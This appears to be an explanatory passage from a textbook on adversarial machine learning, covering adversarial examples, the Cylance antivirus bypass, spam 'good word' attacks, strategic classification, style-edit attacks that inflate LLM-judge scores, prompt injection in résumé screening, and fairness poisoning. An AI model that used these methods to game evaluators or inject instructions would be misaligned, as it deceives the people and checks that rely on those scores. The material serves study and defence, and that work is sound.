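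Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to similar weights. Networks that learn the same task end up sensitive to similar directions, and an attack needs only a roughly correct direction. To test this, they attacked a neural network and gave the altered digits to a simple linear model. When both models made a mistake, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular stored points, agreement was 54.3%. Guessing at random among the nine wrong digits would give 11%, so even very different models shared many of their mistakes.

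### Is linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas some researchers had earlier suspected extreme non-linearity. To support the linear explanation, they noted that the radial basis function network misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits but averaged only 1.2% confidence on those errors.

The derivation proves that a linear rule can be vulnerable, but it doesn't prove that linearity makes deep networks vulnerable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their output follows a straight line within each small region of inputs and bends at the borders. The paper found that an image and its adversarial version were in different regions, whereas they should usually share one if the linear explanation were right. The path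 between them also crossed more bends than a path in a random direction.

Having more features doesn't automatically make a rule more fragile. If an image is enlarged so that each pixel becomes four identical ones, a linear rule can give each copy a quarter of the original weight. The number of features, n, then quadruples, the average weight size, m, falls to a quarter, and ε × m × n stays the same. Shafahi and colleagues proved a more general version of this for enlarged MNIST digits, measuring the attack relative to the size of the image. Ordinary training still produced more fragile classifiers on the larger digits, which the researchers attributed to the training process. The linear account is therefore useful for finding attacks, but it doesn't explain why training produces weights that make them possible.

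### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an answer. They argued that networks pick up patterns that really do predict the correct label but that an attacker can easily erase or fake. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, let g(x) be the value of a feature. The feature is useful if

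average over x of y × g(x) > 0

and it is robustly useful if the average stays positive after the attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each input:

average over x of the minimum, over permitted δ, of y × g(x + δ) > 0

A dog's floppy ears are a robust feature because tiny changes to pixels don't hide them. A faint texture common in photographs of dogs may be useful for recognizing dogs but easily disrupted by such changes. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network learns both kinds of feature.

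The researchers' main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each training photograph slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. A person would see photographs with the wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

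In a stricter version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so a network that learned the visible shapes would label every dog a cat. The new network still scored 43.7%. The tiny changes must therefore have carried information about the classes also present in untouched photographs.

This also explains why an attack made for one network can work on another, since networks that learn from similar data will find similar fragile features. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled photographs, the designs that learned more from these images were also more vulnerable to attacks transferred from the original network.

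*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these features are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose, so they may be less alien than they sound. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that if they are as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

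Ilyas and colleagues accepted that fragile features might not be the only cause of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found evidence that some attacks instead exploit quirks of one trained network. They call these attacks "adversarial bugs". To detect them, they train four more copies of the network from different random seeds. An altered image that also changes the copies' output probably manipulates features of the data, while one that barely affects their output is probably a bug.

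Bugs were much more delicate. After slight rotations, crops and colour changes like those used in training, ordinary gradient attacks kept their false label 95.1% of the time. Attacks built to avoid transferring kept theirs only 3.9% of the time, and the network went back to the original label in 85.7% of cases. Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the permitted change was very small, while larger attacks mostly used fragile features. Attacks that use fragile features are more likely to work on a network the attacker has never seen, so an attacker who can't query the target has reason to prefer them.

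Crawford and colleagues also repeated another of Ilyas's experiments, in which ordinary training on photographs stripped of fragile features produced a partly robust network. Under attacks of a common size, their network classified only 2.0% of images correctly, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on attack inputs. They attributed the gap to fragile features that remained in the photographs.

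### Geometry and inevitability

Other researchers have asked whether any rule could avoid adversarial examples in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The two classes were the surfaces of spheres with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. They trained a network on 50 million points, tested it on 20 million random ones and found no errors.

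A gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. That is very close for this space, where the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart. Each error was a valid input that random testing had missed, so it was both an edge case and a narrow adversarial example.

The researchers then proved that, on this task, a rule with any appreciable error rate must have errors near most points. If a rule gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong in n dimensions, the average distance to an error is at most about 2.33/√n, or 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000. The 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top 1% of a normal distribution. Errors are this close because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. Even if the errors are all packed around one pole, a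 patch covering 1% of the surface stretches almost to the equator, which puts it close to nearly every point.

Shafahi and colleagues proved a related result for images whose n pixels range from 0 to 1. They considered any class to which the rule assigns at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within straight-line distance ε, with probability at least

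1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over all possible images. If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.97%.

Real classes are far from evenly spread, and the guarantee weakens quickly as they become more concentrated. Suppose a class of 3,072-pixel images fills only half the range of each pixel. Then U = 2^3072, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18. Two random images are typically about 23 apart, so a change of 18 is hardly small. The theorem also assumes that the rule labels every image. It could fail to apply to a rule that can return "don't know", although an attacker might then push ordinary images into that category.

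*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if the classes are concentrated in a small volume. Photographs of real objects probably meet this condition, since almost all random arrangements of pixels look like noise. People recognise photographs that fool networks, so at least one system, human vision, copes with these attacks.

Measurements on real images suggest that current networks are more fragile than geometry requires. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and was at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with a lower error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of 1.3. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated how concentrated real datasets are and likewise concluded that this kind of geometry is not the only reason existing classifiers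 are vulnerable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that the sphere results show how a tiny error rate can coexist with errors close to almost every input, but don't show that better rules are impossible.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has done more to connect these explanations than to rule any out. Much of it concerns superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features must then overlap, so activating one also slightly activates others. Suppose a hundred unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. An attacker who activates each of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the "cat" signal. The linear account applies the same arithmetic to pixels instead of features inside the network.

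In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition causes vulnerability. In small artificial networks, increasing superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether training against attacks reduced superposition, which they had to measure indirectly. Nobody had a way to change superposition directly in such a network, so the evidence that it causes vulnerability comes from the artificial networks.

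Stevinson and colleagues obtained sharper results on an artificial task. When the network had enough dimensions to keep its classes separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had to compress the classes so that they overlapped, gradient search found almost exactly the attacks they had calculated from the overlaps. Between networks that differed only in their random seed, attacks transferred 5% of the time if the input features were unrelated, and 98% of the time if strong correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way.

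In real image classifiers, the calculated overlaps predicted the attacks well only under heavy compression. The correlation between predicted and actual attacks was 0.89 when ten classes were compressed into two dimensions, but 0.16 with ten dimensions. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

Superposition and fragile features may be parts of the same explanation for adversarial examples. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), a network trained to resist attacks drops its fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. On an artificial dataset where the researchers had chosen in advance which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those.

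In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the geometry of networks' classes instead of the geometry of the data. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. If a network's "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any image will be close to it.

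These images all began as noise, which varies along all 3,072 dimensions, so the starting points explain part of the figure. Still, among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes resisted attacks better, as the researchers had predicted. This correlation doesn't show that lowering the dimension of the classes would make a network robust.

The evidence favours several causes over one. The mislabelled-photograph experiment is hard to explain without fragile features, but fragile features don't easily explain attacks that work on only one copy of a network.

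### Four hard cases

The narrow definition works best for images, where distance is easy to measure and a small change rarely alters the correct answer. Four examples that fit it less well show where it stops being useful.

A legal but strange Go position has no obvious ordinary position that it was altered from. Even if an attacker started from a normal position, the distance from it would be a poor guide to whether the same player was still winning, because a single extra stone can change that. The position used against KataGo is still an edge case and an adversarial example in the broad sense, and it involves misplaced confidence.

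Whether a sticker on a road or sign meets the narrow definition depends on how the change is measured. Communications of the ACM reports a 2017 experiment in which coloured stickers made a network read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. The stickers greatly changed the pixels they covered, so the attack exceeds a limit on the change to any one pixel, but it could stay within a limit on the number of pixels changed. The attack worked on the network even though a driver would notice the stickers and still recognise the stop sign.

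Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on digits. The network assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with a probability above one half, and its average confidence in those answers was 92.8%. These images are edge cases because they are far from the training data, and an attacker could use them to get a high score for a meaningless input. They fall outside the narrow definition of adversarial examples because they have no ordinary original and no correct label among the available answers, and the researchers treated them as a separate category.

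It is harder to say whether a document with appended text counts as an adversarial example. Suppose a spam filter gives each word a weight, and a spammer adds 50 harmless words with a weight of −0.1 each. The logit falls by 5, as in the linear derivation, while the message still advertises the same product. Fifty words are a small change to a long report but a large one to a short email, so any limit ε on the size of the change is somewhat arbitrary.

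If the added text is an instruction to a language model, the distance between the original and modified inputs doesn't determine whether the changed output is an error. One sentence can legitimately change what the model should do. The output is an error only if the sentence came from someone with no authority to instruct the model.

### How the attacks compare

Bias exploitation uses a systematic tendency, such as reliance on a proxy feature. It also differs because the input can be entirely ordinary. These categories describe what an attacker exploits, and one input can belong to several. For instance, adversarial examples in the narrow sense often mislead through the model's confidence too. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, found that ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks under gradient attack tended to be more confident when wrong than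 when right.

| Attack | Closeness to ordinary data | Knowledge needed | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-case exploitation | Often far away, or a rare combination of normal features; the input may be valid | Usually queries or a similar model to find the failure, but little to reuse it | A wrong decision that the attacker can repeat |
| Confidence exploitation | Anything from a slightly altered photograph to pure noise | Who or what relies on the score, and ideally the score itself | A misleading probability, which may get a wrong answer accepted without review |
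| Bias exploitation | Usually close, and often entirely ordinary | Which features the rule favours | A chosen outcome, often on many different inputs |
| Narrow adversarial example | Within a distance ε of an ordinary input | Gradients, repeated queries or a similar model | A wrong label on an input whose correct answer has not changed |

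## How attackers use a rule's systematic biases

A thief with several stolen cards can exploit the same bias on all of them instead of finding a separate edge case for each. In the fraud rule z = 2a − t − 1, every extra year of account age lowers the logit by 1, which divides the predicted odds of fraud by about 2.7. The bank therefore blocks a 3,000-dollar theft from a one-year-old account (z = 4) but not from a nine-year-old one (z = −4). It lets through any amount up to (t + 1)/2 thousand dollars.

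Suppose the thief has five cards, from accounts aged one, three, five, seven and nine years. Trying 3,000 dollars on each card would bring in 9,000 dollars, because the bank would block the two youngest accounts. A thief who knows that the rule favours old accounts can take 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 dollars, from the youngest account to the oldest, and get 15,000 dollars without being refused. Because a bias makes the direction of the rule's errors predictable, an attacker who discovers it once can use it on many inputs.

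### What "bias" can mean

In the fraud rule's formula, the bias is the constant, −1. "Bias" has three other meanings that matter more for security.

The first is reliance on a proxy, a feature that tends to accompany the right answer but isn't what the rule should detect. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the answer to a feature irrelevant to the intended task, and says a model has learned a shortcut when it bases decisions on such a correlation. In its main example, a classifier meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds uses the background instead of the bird. This shortcut works on most photographs because waterbirds appear more often in front of water. Other shortcuts come from how people collected the data, for instance if only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature.

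Training doesn't prevent a classifier from learning a shortcut, because the labels identify the bird but don't show which pixels matter. In *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025), an ordinarily trained bird classifier averaged 93.3% accuracy, but only 80.3% on its worst combination of bird and background. Anyone who can set the proxy without changing the correct answer can exploit a shortcut, as when a photographer chooses the background or a thief chooses whose card to use.

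Bias can also mean a tilt towards some outputs, whatever the input. If the constant in the fraud rule were −3 instead of −1, the bank's limit for every account would rise by 1,000 dollars. Such a tilt helps anyone who wants the favoured output, but only in cases already fairly close to the boundary. Attackers can also create a tilt by corrupting the training data. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a poisoned spam filter that became more likely to classify messages as spam and so blocked more legitimate mail. That could help an attacker who wants users to switch the filter off, though it doesn't directly benefit a spammer.

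The third meaning is unequal error rates between groups of people. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) cites Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that commercial systems for classifying gender from faces were less accurate for some demographic groups than others. If a face-recognition check wrongly accepted impostors more often for one group, an identity thief could pick victims from that group. More often, the errors harm people in the group with no attacker involved.

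### The antivirus product that favoured a video game

Researchers at the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber found a shortcut in CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify program files as malicious or benign. Their report, *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), explains that the product converted each file into 7,000 numerical features and combined them into a score from −1 (malicious) to 1 (benign). Many of the features depended on which text strings the file contained.

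The product also had a list of exceptions that could override the network for certain families of programs, including a popular online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added the game after false alarms and then retrained the network to recognise it, which might have taught the network to treat the game's text as a sign of safety. Text was also easy to fake, since a program can carry extra text without behaving differently. When the researchers added text from the game to a well-known hacking tool, the tool's score rose from −0.85 to almost 1.

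The same text worked on most other malware. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the average score of 384 malicious files rose from −0.92 to 0.63, and about 84% escaped detection. A stronger version of the method got 340 files (88.54%) through. The malicious features were still present, but the added text counted for more in the network's score.

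The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that publishes warnings about software flaws, described the case in note VU#489481, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The note gives a success rate of about 85%, and a rate of 50% from Cylance's internal tests. Chance explains little of the gap, because a sample of 384 files has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The two sides probably tested different files or different forms of the attack. The centre concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

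Cylance also said, in SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, that the method was not universal and bypassed only one of the product's anti-malware components, in certain circumstances. But Skylight Cyber had run modified malware on machines with the product switched on, and no other component stopped it. Calling the method universal was still an exaggeration, since about one file in nine was detected even under the stronger attack.

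Cylance learned of the flaw on July 18 and released a fix three days later. The fix had three parts:

- The company added checks to the parser, the program that extracts features from a file, so that it could detect tampering and keep it from affecting the score.
- It strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight.
- It removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

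Cylance then declared the vulnerability "fully remediated". The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop attacks that used Skylight Cyber's specific text and to make similar attacks harder to find. But it thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" still let attackers evade detection. It based this on successful attacks on similar networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and acknowledged it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would restrict attackers more. It advised customers to use other layers of detection as well as the patch.

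On September 7, Skylight Cyber reported that its method still worked on the home edition of the product. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they had no way to check. So the repair was incomplete across the company's products, and it's unclear whether it worked where Cylance had applied it. The case is also a poor test of code patches in general, because Cylance changed both the parser and the model.

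The shortcut was also harder to remove because it had a purpose. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight Cyber's chief executive, told Vice that Cylance had favoured games to avoid false alarms, so retraining without losing accuracy "can't be that simple". But Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, expected retraining to be quick once he knew the details.

### Spam filters and good words

Spammers used the same kind of shortcut about fifteen years earlier, by adding words that are common in legitimate mail. A naive Bayes spam filter treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and gives it the weight

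ln(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

A word that appears in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail gets a weight of ln 0.2, or about −1.6. A spammer can add such words to any message, so one list of them can disguise a whole campaign.

Lowd and Meek measured how many words this takes in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which has the same logistic form as the fraud rule, on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. They calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better, even without access to the filter. A spammer who could send test messages needed even fewer words.

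| Source of the words | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Public text, no access to the filter | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter in ordinary use, but it was easier to fool with words the spammer had tested on it. It had learned larger negative weights for some words, so each of those words did more to disguise a message. The figures in the first row are the best case for the spammer, because the collection of texts that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other, and a spammer without access to the filter wouldn't know which to choose.

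Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy that Lowd and Meek found. Before retraining, attacks using test messages reduced the amount of blocked spam by 63% to almost 100%. After retraining on disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. But the spammer in this experiment didn't search for new words after the retraining, and Lowd and Meek said they assumed a defender could retrain faster than spammers could find new word lists.

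In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues proposed adjusting a filter in advance for the attacker's response, but they assumed that the attacker knows everything about the original filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to get past it.

### Strategic classification

Ordinary people also adapt to decision rules. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that predicts pupils' success from the number of books in their parents' home. The correlation is real, but parents who know about it can buy books that nobody reads.

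Their model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant starts with features x and can change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance is worth 1 to a contestant and rejection is worth −1, so a rejected contestant gains 2 by being accepted and will take any penalty below 2 to get there. Jury aims for the final decision f(y) to match the correct answer for the original x.

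Suppose the school wants pupils whose homes had more than 100 books to begin with, and each extra book costs 0.04. Parents will buy up to 49 books, at a cost of 1.96, but not 50. If the school sets the threshold at 101 books, a family with 52 can reach it by buying 49. If it sets the threshold at 150, a family with 101 books will buy 49 more and get in, but a family with 100 would need 50 and won't buy them. The higher threshold makes every decision correct, but families with 101 to 149 books have to buy more to get in, even though they already had enough to qualify.

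This works because the school knows the cost. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn nearly optimal rules when the cost is separable, meaning it depends on one value for the starting point and another for the end point, as with the price of books. They proved that for general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when gaming was modest and the cost function was only roughly right.

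A school could instead keep its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is fragile because details leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies contestants who have to estimate a secret rule from examples.

The model treats every change as gaming, but some changes are real improvements. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) counts changing a feature as gaming if it has no causal effect on the true outcome. Buying books without reading them is gaming, but studying more may improve both a pupil's test score and their knowledge. The difference isn't always obvious. Rewarding punctuality, for example, improves a company's output only if being on time makes people more productive.

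*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) proves that designing a rule that successfully encourages improvement requires solving this kind of causal problem. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) suggests using people's responses to help solve it. If many people change a feature and their outcomes don't improve, the feature was probably only a proxy.

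This distinction is harder to draw for written work than for the bank. Choosing an older account doesn't make a theft legitimate, but rewording a text can either make it clearer or only raise its score.

### Language models as judges

Many developers use language models as judges to score other models' answers, rank chatbots, select training data or review scientific papers. These judges may systematically give higher scores to longer answers, to certain formatting or to whichever of two answers comes first. Some models used for decisions also follow an earlier decision when the input merely claims that someone made one.

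Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, built a program that exploits preferences of this kind. It starts with an answer and applies one of eight style edits, such as changing the tone or length, while trying to keep the meaning. It then submits the result to the judge and records the change in score. To choose an edit, the program adds each one's predicted gain to a bonus for uncertainty and picks the highest total, so it tries unfamiliar edits as well as ones that have worked. It gets 25 attempts and needs only the judge's scores.

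When five judges scored single answers to chatbot questions from 1 to 9, the edits raised the average score by 1.3 to 2.0 points, depending on the judge. More than 65% of the edited answers scored higher than the originals. The program also beat several prompt-injection attacks, which insert instructions for the judge, but the comparison favours the program because each injection attack had only one attempt.

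Part of the gain may also come from better writing or from keeping the best of many noisy scores. The researchers' test on automated paper reviews helps separate these effects because one comparison method had as many attempts but could only rewrite the text for fluency and clarity.

| Judge | Original score | After repeated rewriting | After style attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.63 |
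| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.50 |

The style attack beat plain rewriting by about 0.8 points for the first two judges but only 0.1 to 0.2 for the other three. A version that chose its style edits at random instead of strategically scored within 0.35 points of the full attack for every judge. Most of the advantage over plain rewriting therefore came from the list of known biases, which anyone can compile from published research.

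All five judges gave higher scores to longer answers and to italics. Other preferences conflicted. For example, some judges rewarded special characters and others penalised them. Attacks tuned for one judge often failed on another. A standard correction, which estimates how much of a score is due to length and headings and subtracts it, barely changed the results.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judge models favoured padded answers over shorter versions, while Claude favoured the shorter versions and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Correcting for one bias can also make a judge easier to mislead in other ways. Swapping the order of two answers, a common remedy for position bias, lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on deliberately misleading examples.

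Better instructions may reduce a judge's biases. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), six judges with a detailed scoring guide gave almost all biased answers lower average scores than clean ones, though padding reduced the scores only slightly. The study used fixed sets of biased answers and didn't test an attacker who could keep editing until the score rose, so the result doesn't contradict the attack by Yang and colleagues. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) instead tries to detect and change bias in a judge's internal activations.

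### Language models as résumé screeners

Job applicants can exploit a bias without testing it. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models write their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was widespread. When the same models screened the résumés, most favoured their own versions over the human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

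The researchers also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. An applicant who guesses which model an employer uses could gain this advantage without lying. The guess may not need to be exact, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 strongly favoured their own text over human writing but had no consistent preference for it over text from other models.

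Two simple measures each reduced the preference for AI-written résumés by 17% to 63%. One was telling the screener to ignore who wrote the résumé, and the other was adding votes from smaller models that were worse at recognising their own text. The experiment used older models and simulated shortlists, so the size of the advantage in hiring today is uncertain.

An applicant who uses prompt injection in a résumé tries to give the screener an instruction instead of exploiting its preferences. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found that screeners were most vulnerable when the candidates were similar in quality and few of them used prompt injection. Self-preference may well follow the same pattern, since a small advantage matters most among similar candidates and disappears if everyone has it.

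### Attacks that target fairness

Some attackers may want the disparity itself, to harm a group or discredit an organisation. One way to measure it is statistical parity difference:

SPD = |P(approved | group 1) − P(approved | group 0)|

If a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women, the SPD is 0.2. It reaches 1 if the lender approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) increase this gap by poisoning the training data. They add records of people from the favoured group with good outcomes and people from the other group with bad ones, choosing cases where a stand-in model currently predicts the opposite. As these records accumulate, group membership becomes the best predictor of the label. They prove that with enough of these records, a naive Bayes classifier will decide by group alone.

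They tested the attack on data about credit, drug use and reoffending, with gender as the group. For logistic regression on the reoffending data, the SPD rose by 0.768 and accuracy fell by 0.281. These results come from adding one poisoned record for every clean one, which few attackers could do. Accuracy fell by as much as 0.419, which a developer who checked the model on clean data would notice. An older attack raised the same logistic regression's SPD by 0.608 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.134, so it might be more dangerous in practice.

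Attackers can act more directly in federated learning, where participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. A malicious participant can send back a deliberately unfair copy. *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025) presents one such attack. According to the summary in *Fairis* (2026), the attack increased disparity by up to 90%, and FairFed, a method that takes fairness into account when combining the copies, didn't contain it. *Fairis* proposes limiting how much any participant can influence the combined model.

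While all of these attacks create or worsen a bias during training, Cerreta and Costa exploit differences already present in a finished classifier. Their program sends it altered images and searches for changes that affect its output differently for different groups. Without access to the weights or training data, they turned a commercial-grade filter for indecent images into one that classifies faces by demographic group. The filter's operator would then be running and paying for a task it never intended to offer.

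### Whether removing unfair bias removes exploitable bias

Work on fairness probably also improves security. Many unfair decisions come from shortcuts, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that the technical differences between the two problems are small enough for each field to use the other's methods. If a filter for abusive comments relies on words that name an identity, it may treat some groups unfairly, and an abusive writer may be able to change the filter's decision by adding or removing such a word. Making the filter ignore those words would fix both the unfairness and the security weakness.

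In a repair of this kind, Zheng and colleagues find internal features that lead a model to give the same answer for examples of different classes, then retrain the model's last layer to stop using them. The worst group is the combination of class and irrelevant attribute on which the model is least accurate.

| Task | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 80.3% → 90.8% | 93.3% → 95.0% |
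| Abusive comments | 58.5% → 79.9% | 92.2% → 88.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 22.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 79.0% |

Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy on fixed groups, so the gains don't show how accurate the repaired models would be against an attacker searching for any remaining shortcuts. The X-ray model's average accuracy also fell by almost 12 points. An antivirus company might not accept that loss, even if a hospital would for fairer results.

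Fairness audits can miss exploitable biases because many of these biases have nothing to do with groups of people. No fairness audit would have tested whether an antivirus product was biased toward treating a video game as safe. Xu and colleagues make the same point about hiring. Existing audits test for differences between protected groups, so they miss a screener's bias toward its own writing.

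An individual attacker can also exploit a rule that has equal error rates across groups. The bank could adjust its fraud rule to make the same share of mistakes for men and women, while every extra year of account age still lowered the logit by 1. The thief with five cards would still take 15,000 dollars. A fairness measure can even create a new weakness. If the bank set separate limits for different groups and relied on customers to report their own group, a fraudster opening an account could claim to belong to the group with the highest limit. Cerreta and Costa also cite work by Chang and colleagues showing that attackers can manipulate algorithms designed to be fair into producing biased results.

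Closing off an exploit also doesn't make a rule fair. If thieves couldn't learn the age of any account, they could no longer pick the best cards, but an honest customer with a one-year-old account still couldn't spend more than 1,000 dollars at a time.

Work on fairness is therefore most likely to improve security when an attacker can easily choose or change the unfair feature. A developer can check for this by listing what outsiders control and measuring how much changing each item moves the score when the correct answer stays the same. For the fraud rule, that list would have to include the choice of victim, even though a thief can't change an account's age.

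## Why a learned rule can be wrong and highly confident

The fraud rule's confidence that a payment is legitimate grows without limit as the account gets older. For a 3,000-dollar payment from a twenty-year-old account, a = 3 and t = 20, so z = 6 − 20 − 1 = −15. The fraud probability is then about 0.0000003, which puts the odds that the payment is legitimate at more than three million to one. To justify those odds, a bank would need records of millions of similar payments. If its records cover only one-year-old and five-year-old accounts, it has none. The age-blind rule, which is equally accurate, would classify the same payment as fraud.

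This kind of error can happen without an attacker. If the payment is a theft, the bank is extremely confident and wrong, even if the thief picked the card at random.

### What calibration promises

Let f(x) be the rule's decision on input x, y the correct answer and c(x) the confidence. The rule is calibrated on a distribution D of inputs if, for every confidence value c,

P(f(x) = y | c(x) = c) = c, with x drawn from D

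If a calibrated rule approves 1,000 payments with 98.2% confidence each, about 982 should be legitimate and the other 18 or so should be thefts. Calibration limits the average number of thefts, but not which payments they are.

Suppose thieves work out what those 18 thefts had in common and add 100 more of the same kind. The rule's accuracy falls to 89.3% (982 of 1,100 payments), but its confidence is still 98.2%, even on the thefts, all of which it gets wrong. Calibration, like a promised error rate, holds only for the usual mix of inputs, and the thieves have changed that mix.

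Calibration can also get worse without an attacker. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs. Calibration worsened most in the network trained in the ordinary way.

A calibrated rule may be useless even on the distribution it was calibrated for. A rule that gives every payment the average fraud rate as its probability of fraud is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

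### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Few inputs in a test set have exactly the same confidence, so testers usually sort them into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = sum over bins of (share of inputs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Here is an invented test of 1,000 payments with three bins:

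| Average confidence | Payments | Correct decisions | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 600 | 576 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.047, so confidence differs from accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on average.

A bin with a small overall gap between confidence and accuracy can include a group of decisions with a much larger gap. For example, the 576 correct decisions in the top bin might consist of all 500 decisions about one kind of account and only 76 of the 100 about another. Confidence would then be 0.22 too high for the second kind, but the bin's overall gap would still be 0.02.

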